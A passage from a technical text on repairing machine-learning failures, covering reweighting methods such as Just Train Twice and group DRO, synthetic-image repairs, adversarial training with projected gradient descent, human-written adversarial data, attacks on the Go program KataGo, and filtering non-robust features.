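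The failures' share of the training mix is a more useful figure than the number added, because 200 failures would dominate a set of 300 examples but have little effect in one of 80,000. The team also has to choose between retraining the whole model and retraining only its last layer, which is quicker but can't help if the earlier layers never compute the feature the model needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeFix* that fine-tuning on retrieved failures, as AdaVision does, can lower accuracy on images the model used to get right. The usual precaution is to mix the failures with ordinary training examples.

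### Just Train Twice

The cheapest recipe needs no new data and no list of slices. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) named it in the title of their paper, *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a standard model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the set E of training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from the start, with the loss on every example in E multiplied by λ.

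If ℓ(i) is the loss on example i, the second model minimises

λ · Σ ℓ(i) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(i) over all other examples

The first model has to be stopped early or otherwise kept from memorising the training data. A large network trained for long enough will fit every training example, as the standard Waterbirds network did, which leaves E empty. A network stopped early has mostly learned the easiest pattern, so E contains many of the examples that don't fit that pattern. But E also contains mislabelled examples, and the second round of training gives those extra weight too.

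### How much weight the failures should get

In the running example, E is the 5% of training examples where the spurious feature is wrong. Weighting them by λ divides the odds that the spurious feature is right by λ, so its log-odds fall from ln 19 to ln(19/λ). The robust feature's log-odds stay at ln 4, because it is right 80% of the time whether or not the spurious feature is right.

The classifier switches to the robust feature once λ exceeds 19/4 = 4.75, because the spurious feature's log-odds, ln(19/λ), then fall below the robust feature's, ln 4. At λ = 19 the spurious feature has log-odds of zero and the classifier ignores it. Beyond 19 the log-odds are negative, so the classifier uses the feature as evidence for the opposite label. Once λ exceeds 4 × 19 = 76, this reversed evidence outweighs the robust feature.

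| λ | Failures' share of the weighted training data | What the classifier follows when the evidence conflicts | Accuracy when the spurious feature is right 95% / 50% / 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | The spurious feature | 95% / 50% / 10% |
| 4 | 17% | The spurious feature | 95% / 50% / 10% |
| 10 | 34% | The robust feature | 80% / 80% / 80% |
| 19 | 50% | The robust feature | 80% / 80% / 80% |
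| 100 | 84% | The opposite of the spurious feature | 5% / 50% / 90% |

Retraining is useful when failures make up 20% to 80% of the training set. With less weight on failures, it changes no answers, and with more, it creates a new failure that is worse on the original data than the old one. In a training set of 1,000 examples with 50 failures, reaching 20% takes about 188 more counterexamples, and reaching 50% takes 900.

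Within the useful range, λ still affects the classifier's confidence. At λ = 19, the classifier assigns every answer a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time, whatever happens to the spurious feature. At λ = 10, it assigns 88% to answers on which both features agree, but only 80% of those answers are right if the spurious feature becomes noise.

If the team used an ordinary validation set, it would pick the wrong λ. The set has the same 95% correlation as the training data, so a model trained with any λ below 4.75 scores 95%, but every successfully repaired model scores 80%. To choose λ well, the team needs validation data in which it can measure accuracy on the counterexamples separately.

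The effect of reweighting also depends on whether the team upweights only the errors or the whole slice that contains them. The two features disagree in 230 of the 1,000 examples, where the spurious feature is right in 190 and the robust one in 40. Multiplying the whole slice by ten raises those counts to 1,900 and 400, so the classifier still follows the spurious feature. Weights that depend only on the inputs leave P(y|x) the same, so they cannot change a classifier that already makes the best prediction for every input. Just Train Twice avoids this problem because whether an example belongs to E depends on its label as well as its input. Input-only weights can still help a model that has seen too few examples of a slice to learn it.

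### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights automatically, but someone has to define the groups and say which group each training example belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large neural networks in the paper for which they built Waterbirds. Instead of the overall average loss, group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise over models: max over groups g of L(g)

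In practice the algorithm keeps a weight q(g) for each group. At every step it measures the groups' losses, updates each weight by

q(g) ← q(g) · exp(η · L(g)),

rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. The number η controls how fast the weights move.

Suppose the running example has two groups, one where the spurious feature matches the label and one where it doesn't. The original classifier has an average log loss of 0.05 on the first and 2.27 on the second. If the groups start with equal weights and η is 0.1, one update changes the weights to about 44% and 56%. Training settles where the two groups have equal loss, which is where the classifier ignores the spurious feature. This is the same solution as λ = 19, but finding it doesn't require a search over λ.

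A large network can fit every training group perfectly. All the group losses are then close to zero, so group DRO has no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with ordinary settings raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. Accuracy reached 84.6% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from memorising the small groups.

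### What the two methods achieved

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with standard training. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Group labels needed for training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |

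Across two image datasets and two text datasets, Just Train Twice closed about 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. Both methods had lower average accuracy than standard training, as we would expect from the running example. Although Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, Liu and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and the stopping point.

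Later work weakened the case for both algorithms. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods with simply reweighting or subsampling the data until classes or groups are equally common. Balancing did about as well, trained faster and had no additional settings to tune. The paper also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than during training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested many algorithms on a wider range of shifts and found that existing methods help with some kinds of shift but not others. When group labels weren't available, choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well.

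### Repairs with synthetic images

SafeFix, built by Xu and colleagues, adds new images of rare types. It tags validation images with attributes such as hair colour, then flags any attribute that appears in under 5% of images and on which the model's accuracy is more than one percentage point below average. The system then edits real training photographs to give them the flagged attributes. Stable Diffusion generates the edited images, and ControlNet makes it follow the outlines of the originals. Each edited image keeps the original's label.

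The generator makes mistakes, and in one case it turned the background red when the prompt asked for red hair. A vision-language model therefore checks whether each picture shows the requested attributes and still fits its label, and the system discards those that fail. About 70% to 80% pass. The system adds these to the full original training set and retrains the whole model.

The main test was deciding whether people in CelebA portraits are wearing lipstick, with 80,000 training and 20,000 validation images. The flagged attributes for ResNet-18, a standard image network, were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. Its accuracy without repair was 90.68%. Xu and colleagues also removed the editing and the filter separately.

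| Source of the added images | 1,000 added | 5,000 added | 10,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only | 90.93% | 90.87% | 90.76% |
| Text prompts, then the filter | 91.15% | 90.73% | 91.35% |
| Edited training photographs | 91.35% | 91.32% | 91.54% |
| Edited photographs, then the filter | 91.69% | 91.38% | 91.71% |

Editing real photographs helped more than filtering did. Using ten times as many images brought almost no further improvement, and Xu and colleagues suggest that adding many similar synthetic images has diminishing returns. Two other kinds of network also improved with 1,000 images, by 0.9 and 2.6 points.

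It is less clear whether retraining fixed the specific failures it targeted. Adding 10,000 synthetic images raised the share of red-haired people in the training data from about 3% to 14%, and the number of correct answers on the 621 red-haired validation images rose from 559 to 567. This gain of 1.3 percentage points is only slightly larger than the gain of about one point over all images. On a second task, recognising ten kinds of object, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%. Those percentages are consistent with 72 and 77 correct answers out of 103, a difference of five images.

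The number of flagged attribute combinations also fell after retraining, from 10 to 4 on the lipstick task and from 13 to 7 on the object task. But the researchers used the same validation images to find the weak slices and to score the repair. Chance alone moves the measured accuracy of a 621-image slice by about 1.2 points, so some slices will have crossed the one-point threshold by bad luck, and these tend to recover after any retraining.

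Their best evidence for targeting diagnosed failures is a comparison on CLIP, a network originally built to match images with text. Yellow and red hair were both rare, but CLIP's accuracy was low only on yellow hair. Adding images with yellow hair raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. This suggests that rarity alone is a poor reason to add synthetic data.

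Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, gave synthetic failures an explicit weight, much like the λ above:

total loss = loss on original data + λ · loss on synthetic data

ChatGPT listed backgrounds in which each type of object rarely appears, CLIP matched each failure to one of these backgrounds, and Stable Diffusion generated images of the object against that background. Retraining only the last layer, with five synthetic images per failure, reportedly improved accuracy on hard groups by about 21% across 40 image models. The 20,000 test images had played no part in finding the failures, a safeguard SafeFix lacks. Models of the same family typically shared more than 80% of their failures, so one synthetic set could help repair several models.

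### Repairing an object detector

Zhang and colleagues tried to make a detector better at finding bicycles partly hidden by a person. They used GH-ESD to find likely cases among 3,252 training photographs of bicycles, then fine-tuned the detector with a version of group DRO. They defined the groups by type of object and by whether the photograph probably contained a partly hidden bicycle. The comparison model trained on the same photographs without groups. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Average precision measures both how many objects the detector finds and how well it avoids false detections, while average recall measures only how many it finds.

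| Detector | Average precision on bicycles | Average recall on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Fine-tuned on all bicycle photographs | 28.58 | 41.14 |
| Fine-tuned with GH-ESD's groups | 33.59 | 47.09 |

The grouped version looks much better, but it also trained with a learning rate five times as high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the groups from that of larger steps. The adaptive part of group DRO probably contributed little, because η was only 0.00001. Training took about 2,000 updates (ten passes through the photographs in batches of 16), so a group whose loss stayed one unit above another's would end up with a weight only about 2% larger. Any benefit from the grouping must have come mostly from the starting weights, which gave rare and common groups equal influence. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much the detector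 improved on the hidden ones.

A second experiment compared slices found by different tools. For GH-ESD, Domino and FACTS, another method based on embeddings, Zhang and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using the images that most and least resembled the discovered slices. For LADDER, they used its own procedure, which trains one classifier per slice and combines them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with GH-ESD, 89.8% with Domino, 89.6% with LADDER and 88.9% with FACTS. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

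On CelebA, GH-ESD reached 88.2%, LADDER 87.8%, Domino 82.7% and FACTS 60.0%. Domino and FACTS both had a Precision@10 of 0.90 there, but their results after repair differed by more than 22 points. A high score for the ten most typical images of a slice is evidently a poor guide to the many other images that a repair trains on.

### Fine-tuning a language model on its failures

Huang and colleagues retrained two language models on the questions that ProbeLLM had found. They mixed questions the model had failed with questions it had answered correctly, so that it would not forget how to answer those. They trained the models with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question eight times and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that GPT-5.2 judges correct and 0 for each it judges wrong.

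Accuracy on a set of failure-prone questions rose as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 questions, counting both kinds. Further growth helped less, and accuracy fell slightly at the largest size. Huang and colleagues suspect that many near-identical failures bias the model towards narrow patterns. This is plausible because ProbeLLM's "micro" search deliberately produces variations on one question, but they did not test the explanation.

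Scores on unused questions from the original benchmarks stayed stable, which is some evidence that retraining did not harm general performance. The failure-prone test questions also came from ProbeLLM, so the improvement applies to the kind of question its search produces.

### Repairs that can be checked on every input

In all these experiments the researchers tested a sample and hoped it was representative. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, worked with tasks small enough to test exhaustively. Their models are Transformer Programs, neural networks with restrictions that let researchers convert what the network has learned into readable Python code.

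In the counting task, the model has to output, for each value in a sequence, how often that value occurs, so the correct answer for 1, 5, 1, 2 is 2, 1, 2, 1. With six possible values and sequences of one to seven values, there are 335,922 inputs. One trained program got every answer right on its sampled test set, but when given seven copies of the value 4, it answered six at every position instead of seven.

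The code shows that the program counted seven copies correctly but failed because "seven" was not among its possible answers. Its list of answers came from the training data, which had no example with seven equal values. The chance that all seven values in a random sequence are equal is only 1 in 46,656.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on every input and found 42 failures. It failed on all 6 inputs in which a value occurs seven times and on 36 of the 216 in which the most frequent value occurs six times. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. The missing answer, "seven", explains only 6 of the failures. On the other 36, the correct answer, "six", was on the list, but the model gave a different one.

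To repair the model, the researchers built 45% of the training examples to contain high counts. In most of these examples, all the values were identical. They retrained the whole model five times, each time from a different random starting point (seed). All five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

The same approach made sorting worse. In this task, the model had to put up to six values in ascending order. Each value was one of five, which gives 19,530 possible inputs. A typical failure was to turn six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. The table shows how many inputs the model sorted incorrectly for each of five seeds under each training recipe.

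| Training data for sorting | Failures by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random examples | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% high-count examples | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% high-count examples | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 45% high-count examples | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% examples resembling the remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| 30% targeted examples, with varied ordinary ones kept | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
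| 50% targeted examples, with varied ordinary ones kept | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

With the 45% recipe, every seed now correctly sorted all five sequences of six identical values, the failures the recipe targeted. But the average number of failures rose from 11 to 48. Testing only the targeted failures would have missed this increase.

The selected recipe mixed 30% targeted examples with varied ordinary ones. The median seed had 2 failures, down from 9 with ordinary training, but one seed had 68, which pushed the mean above the original mean of 11. Only one seed passed every input, and it had 14 failures when the targeted share rose to 50%. Lee and colleagues picked that success from about 30 retraining runs and say it does not show that the repair is reliable.

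Two differences between the tasks probably matter. The counting failures shared one property, a high count that was rare or absent in the training data, and examples with that property were easy to generate. The sorting failures were more varied. After the researchers had dealt with identical values, errors remained on sequences where one value appears three or four times and the others once.

The other difference is that repeated difficult examples seem to have replaced distinct ordinary ones in the sorting data, according to Lee and colleagues' analysis. There are only five sequences of identical values for each length, so a recipe that relies on them produces mostly repeats. The researchers got the best results after they removed duplicates from the ordinary data and kept it as a base. Counting may also be less sensitive to changes in the training data because it is a simpler computation.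 A correct counting program that the researchers wrote by hand needed one layer, while their sorting program needed three. They did not run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

More random training data did not substitute for targeted cases. A third task was to rank values by how often they occur. Raising the number of requested random examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered the average share of correct output positions from 81.8% to 69.2%. Earlier failures had often involved ties, where values occur equally often. After retraining on a larger dataset with many more ties, the share of fully correct answers rose from 16.5% to 57.6%, but these two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers also enlarged the model and put more ties in the test. For the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the old program returned 4, 4, 1 and the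 retrained one returned 4, 1, 1.

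## Repeating the loop against an adversary

The repairs in the last section ran the loop once or a few times, mostly on failures in existing data. Adversarial training runs it at every training step, on inputs altered to make the current model fail. It skips diagnosis because its designer has already specified which kind of failure to look for.

### The formula and one step of the search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as a single formula:

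minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its loss, and Δ(x), as before, is the set of changes an attacker may make to x. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. If the final value were close to zero, hardly any permitted change could fool the model, which retraining on a fixed list of failures can't guarantee.

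For a large network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats this step:

new x = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L) ]

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. If a pixel has moved past the limit, the projection Π then sets it back to the limit.

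On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers let each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 255) change by at most 8. The search started from a random point within that limit and took seven steps of size 2. The table shows one step for two invented pixels.

| Original value | Value before the step | Gradient | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
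| 120 | 127 | +0.03 | 129 | 128 |
| 60 | 55 | −0.20 | 53 | 53 |

The first pixel may not exceed 128, so the projection moves it back. The second may go as low as 52, so it stays at 53.

### Why the attack has to be repeated

In the running example, suppose an attacker can make the spurious feature indicate either label but can't change the robust feature. The original classifier predicts the label that the spurious feature indicates, so the attacker makes that feature indicate the wrong label, and accuracy under attack is 0%. A new classifier trained only on these failures would learn to predict the opposite of the label the spurious feature indicates. The attacker would then make the feature indicate the right label, and accuracy would be 0% again.

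Adversarial training avoids this oscillation by changing the model only slightly between attacks. While the classifier gives the spurious feature positive weight, training on the attacked inputs lowers that weight. Once the weight is negative, the attack reverses direction and training raises the weight. The weight settles near zero, so the classifier ends up using only the robust feature. Its accuracy is 80% with or without the attack, which is 15 points lower than an unprotected classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

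The result depends on which feature the attacker can alter. If the attacker could alter only the robust feature, the same procedure would remove it and keep the spurious one. This would be an extreme version of the shift towards spurious features that Moayeri and colleagues found.

### How good the search is, and what the training costs

The training depends on how well the inner search finds inputs with high loss. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find inputs with much higher loss. This doesn't rule out isolated failures that a gradient-based search would miss.

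Training against a weaker search failed. When training used a single large step instead of several small ones, the network fitted the narrow set of altered images this produced. It had no resistance to the multi-step attack and also did poorly on ordinary images.

Training with the seven-step search gave 87.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% after standard training. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A figure such as "46% robust" therefore applies only to a particular attack and limit. Training also takes much longer, because the seven search steps add seven gradient computations to every model update. When trained against strong attacks, small networks sometimes failed to learn and gave every image the same label.

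Later networks did better on a harder task. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2023) tested models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with changes of up to 4 per colour value. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt, a newer design, scored 76.1% on ordinary photographs and 58.0% under attack. A standard ResNet-50 had the same score on ordinary photographs but 0.0% under attack. The most accurate standard network scored 87.3% on ordinary photographs, about 11 points more than the robust ConvNeXt. These figures are from 2023, and image models in 2026 may do better.

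### Attacks that the training did not include

A real attacker need not respect the limit that the defender trained against. The earlier version of the same paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), measured how far protection carries over to other attacks. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against one kind of change, then tested them on six others, including warped images and simulated fog and snow. For each attack A, they added up the accuracies at six strengths and compared the sum with the best that training directly against A could achieve:

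score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as networks trained for that very attack.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
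| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some protection carries over to other kinds of attack. But raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks and lowered it against the others. A team that tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have taken this for progress. Adding a second kind of attack to the training brought almost no improvement, although it took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training alone.

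Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test on all of ImageNet with a set of eight attacks and reported plain accuracy, so their figures are not comparable with the scores above. For ResNet-50, ℓ2 training raised average accuracy under the eight attacks from 1.6% to 13.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 76.1% to 56.1%. ℓ∞ training raised the average to 10.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 54.5%. Accuracy after ℓ2 training varied widely between attacks. It was 39.7% against an attack that alters the image in its compressed JPEG form, but only 0.3% against one that lays coloured polygons over the picture.

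Some standard networks did better than both. A large ConvNeXt-V2 with no adversarial training averaged 19.2% under the eight attacks, even though it scored 0.0% against the ℓ∞ attack. More varied training images also helped. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training with a limit of 4 gave 37.3% against unseen attacks. Adding PixMix, which alters training images without attacking the model, raised this to 45.1% and ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

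### When people write the failures

A tiny change to a photograph doesn't change its correct label, so a computer can produce failures without human supervision. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and so change the correct label. For language tasks, researchers have therefore often paid people to write examples that fool the current model and asked other people to check the answers. The researchers can then retrain the model and have the writers try to fool the new version.

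*Adversarial NLI* (Nie et al., 2019) ran three such rounds on natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. As summarised in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela et al., 2021), more rounds improved performance on adversarial examples, and training on a mixture of old and adversarial data also improved results on the original test sets. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) reports that many errors remained after the few rounds that this and similar projects ran.

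Kaushik and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are better training data than ordinary ones. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups, and 741 people wrote questions in a single round. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three saw the same short Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay. Workers facing a model also earned a bonus for each question it got wrong, and could double their pay by fooling it every time.

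Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better than those trained on ordinary questions when tested on sets that other researchers had built adversarially. RoBERTa, a third model, answered 21.9% of one such set exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of twelve other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six. The table shows the share of exactly right answers on three of these datasets.

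| Questions used to train BERT | BioASQ (biomedicine) | HotpotQA (combining several facts) | SQuAD (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that had fooled BERT | 23.5% | 27.2% | 42.6% |
| A random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 30.3% | 37.5% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 35.1% | 41.2% | 56.4% |

Each row of the table used about 11,300 questions. Keeping only the successful attempts made the training data worse, much as weighting failures too heavily did in the running example. The mix of questions may explain this. In one validation set, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them and seem to have favoured arithmetic. Adversarial data did help RoBERTa on DROP, a dataset that requires numerical reasoning and was also built adversarially.

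### Why twenty rounds gave a different answer

Wallace and colleagues returned to natural language inference and ran twenty rounds instead of one. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old scientific, historical and narrative texts. One group of writers worked without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 passed checking.

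The test set consisted of about 1,000 statements on the same ten passages. Eight researchers, including three of the paper's authors, wrote them without interacting with a model. After four rounds, ordinary data still gave the best accuracy, but adding more of it soon stopped helping. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The third group's examples also had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and fewer accidental clues to the answer.

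| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Adversarial examples per passage | About 3 | About 690 |
| Main non-adversarial test | Twelve existing datasets | Expert-written statements on the training passages |
| Better training data on that test | Ordinary | Adversarial |

The number of rounds explains part of the difference. Ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of the longer study, as it did in the single-round experiment. Repetition probably matters because it changes what people write. Once retraining has fixed a weakness, writers no longer earn the bonus for exploiting it, so they have to look for a new one. The share of attempts that fooled the model fell as the researchers updated it, but stayed roughly level for the model they left unchanged.

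Retraining between rounds can't be the whole explanation, though. The group that faced the fixed model in effect had one very long round, and its data was still better than ordinary data by the end. With hundreds of statements per passage, even people attacking a fixed model may eventually cover most of a passage's difficulties, but three questions per passage give them far less opportunity to do so.

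The choice of test set matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues tested new statements about familiar passages, while Kaushik and colleagues tested whether training on Wikipedia passages carried over to subjects such as biomedicine. Thorough coverage of a small area helps on the first test, but a skewed mix of training questions lowers scores on the second. The tasks also differed, so the two studies can't show how much each factor contributed. Together, they support using many rounds for a narrow, stable task, and a large share of ordinary data when the model will be used on unfamiliar material.

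### New attacks on repaired Go programs

Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, but amateurs could defeat the adversary. It won with a "cyclic" attack, which leads the program to form a ring of stones and then misjudge whether the ring is safe. The attack worked even though Go should be an easy place to defend a model, because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well against attackers does not conflict with playing well in general.

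In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the attack. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against the repaired program, the adversary's win rate rose to 92%. The further training took only 8% as much computation as the defence and produced a slight variant of the old strategy.

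In the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. This tested whether the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

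The table gives the results against new or further-trained adversaries. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
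| The same, with positions from both attacks above added, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the final program beat all the earlier adversaries when given enough search. The separately trained adversary almost never won once the program had 4,096 visits, but at 512 visits it won most games, after training with less than 5% of the computation spent on the program. To a human player, the cyclic attacks differ only in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and all are about equally easy to answer. KataGo evidently learned to handle particular versions without learning what they have in common.

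The transformer's losses show that the convolutional design is not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises against an opponent with the same blind spots, and suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. They also want ways of finding attacks that take less computation. In the alternating rounds, the search for attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from. Blocking any one fixed attack took comparatively little, so the computation needed to find the next attack is a better measure of a repair than the last attack's win rate. They also propose updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker no longer trains against a fixed opponent.

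## Removing non-robust features and their interactions

Some repairs try to remove unwanted features, either from the training images or from the trained model. Retraining on failures instead leaves every feature in the data and changes only how well each one predicts the label.

### Filtering the training data

Ilyas and colleagues filtered the images of CIFAR-10. Nobody has a list of the adversarially non-robust features in a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as the filter:

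1. Train a network adversarially. Its second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and the final decision uses only that list.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of this second image in 1,000 small steps, so that its list of numbers comes as close as possible to g(x).
4. Label the result y and put it in a new, "robustified" training set.
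5. Train a new network on that set in the ordinary way, without attacks.

The filtering works because the starting image is random. The adjusted image keeps whatever the robust network ignores in the starting image, and those leftover features don't predict y because the starting image was chosen independently of y. In the running example, this would mean replacing each case's spurious feature with that of a randomly chosen case, which would leave the robust feature as the only one that predicts the label.

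The table shows accuracy on the original test images. Attack sizes are ℓ2 distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on the robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on a set filtered through a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

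The third network was trained without attacks, yet it resisted the smaller attack far better than a standard network did. It was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to filter its training images. Part of this gap arises because those images look unusual. Under the smaller attack, the third network's accuracy was 77% on the robustified training images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on ordinary images.

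The last row of the table suggests that fragile features predict labels well, and a second experiment tested this more strictly. The researchers changed each training image slightly so that a standard network misclassified it, then labeled the image with the network's incorrect class. A person might see a dog in an image labeled "cat", because only the slight change connects the image to its new label. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

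That version chose the wrong class at random. In a harder version, each class had a fixed replacement, so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to a wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The harder version also rules out Goh's mixtures as the explanation. If the network had relied on such mixtures, the attack would have flipped only their fragile, useless part. The new network would then have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong class, and it would have failed on the test images.

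### Are the fragile features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a feature can help a supervised classifier without containing much information about the image, as a meaningless sticker added to every picture of a cat would. They argued that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels, and tried three ways of training such networks: to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same, to fill in hidden patches, and to remove noise.

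For each method, they trained a network on the filtered images, put a simple linear classifier on top and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. Each feature set's score was its lowest ratio across the three methods and supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.79 and the non-robust ones 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.67 and 0.13, although the non-robust features kept a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning. Attacks also transferred well between different supervised networks but poorly between networks trained with different methods.

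The earlier result concerned supervised classifiers, so this objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does matter for repairs, because someone who plans to reuse the network for other purposes may lose little by removing the non-robust features.

Li and colleagues' second objection is more damaging to filtering as a repair. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, on networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 4. One supervised network kept 12.37% accuracy, while the least robust of the four learning methods kept 0.23%. They concluded that robust features alone don't make a robust model, and that part of the vulnerability must lie in the model itself.

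### Why the filter leaks

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the original experiments on CIFAR-10 and confirmed the weakness, but gave another reason for it. Networks trained on the relabelled images again learned to classify ordinary ones, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. The network trained on robustified images scored 42.2% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 3, and 2.0% when the limit was 8. The adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6% under the same limits.

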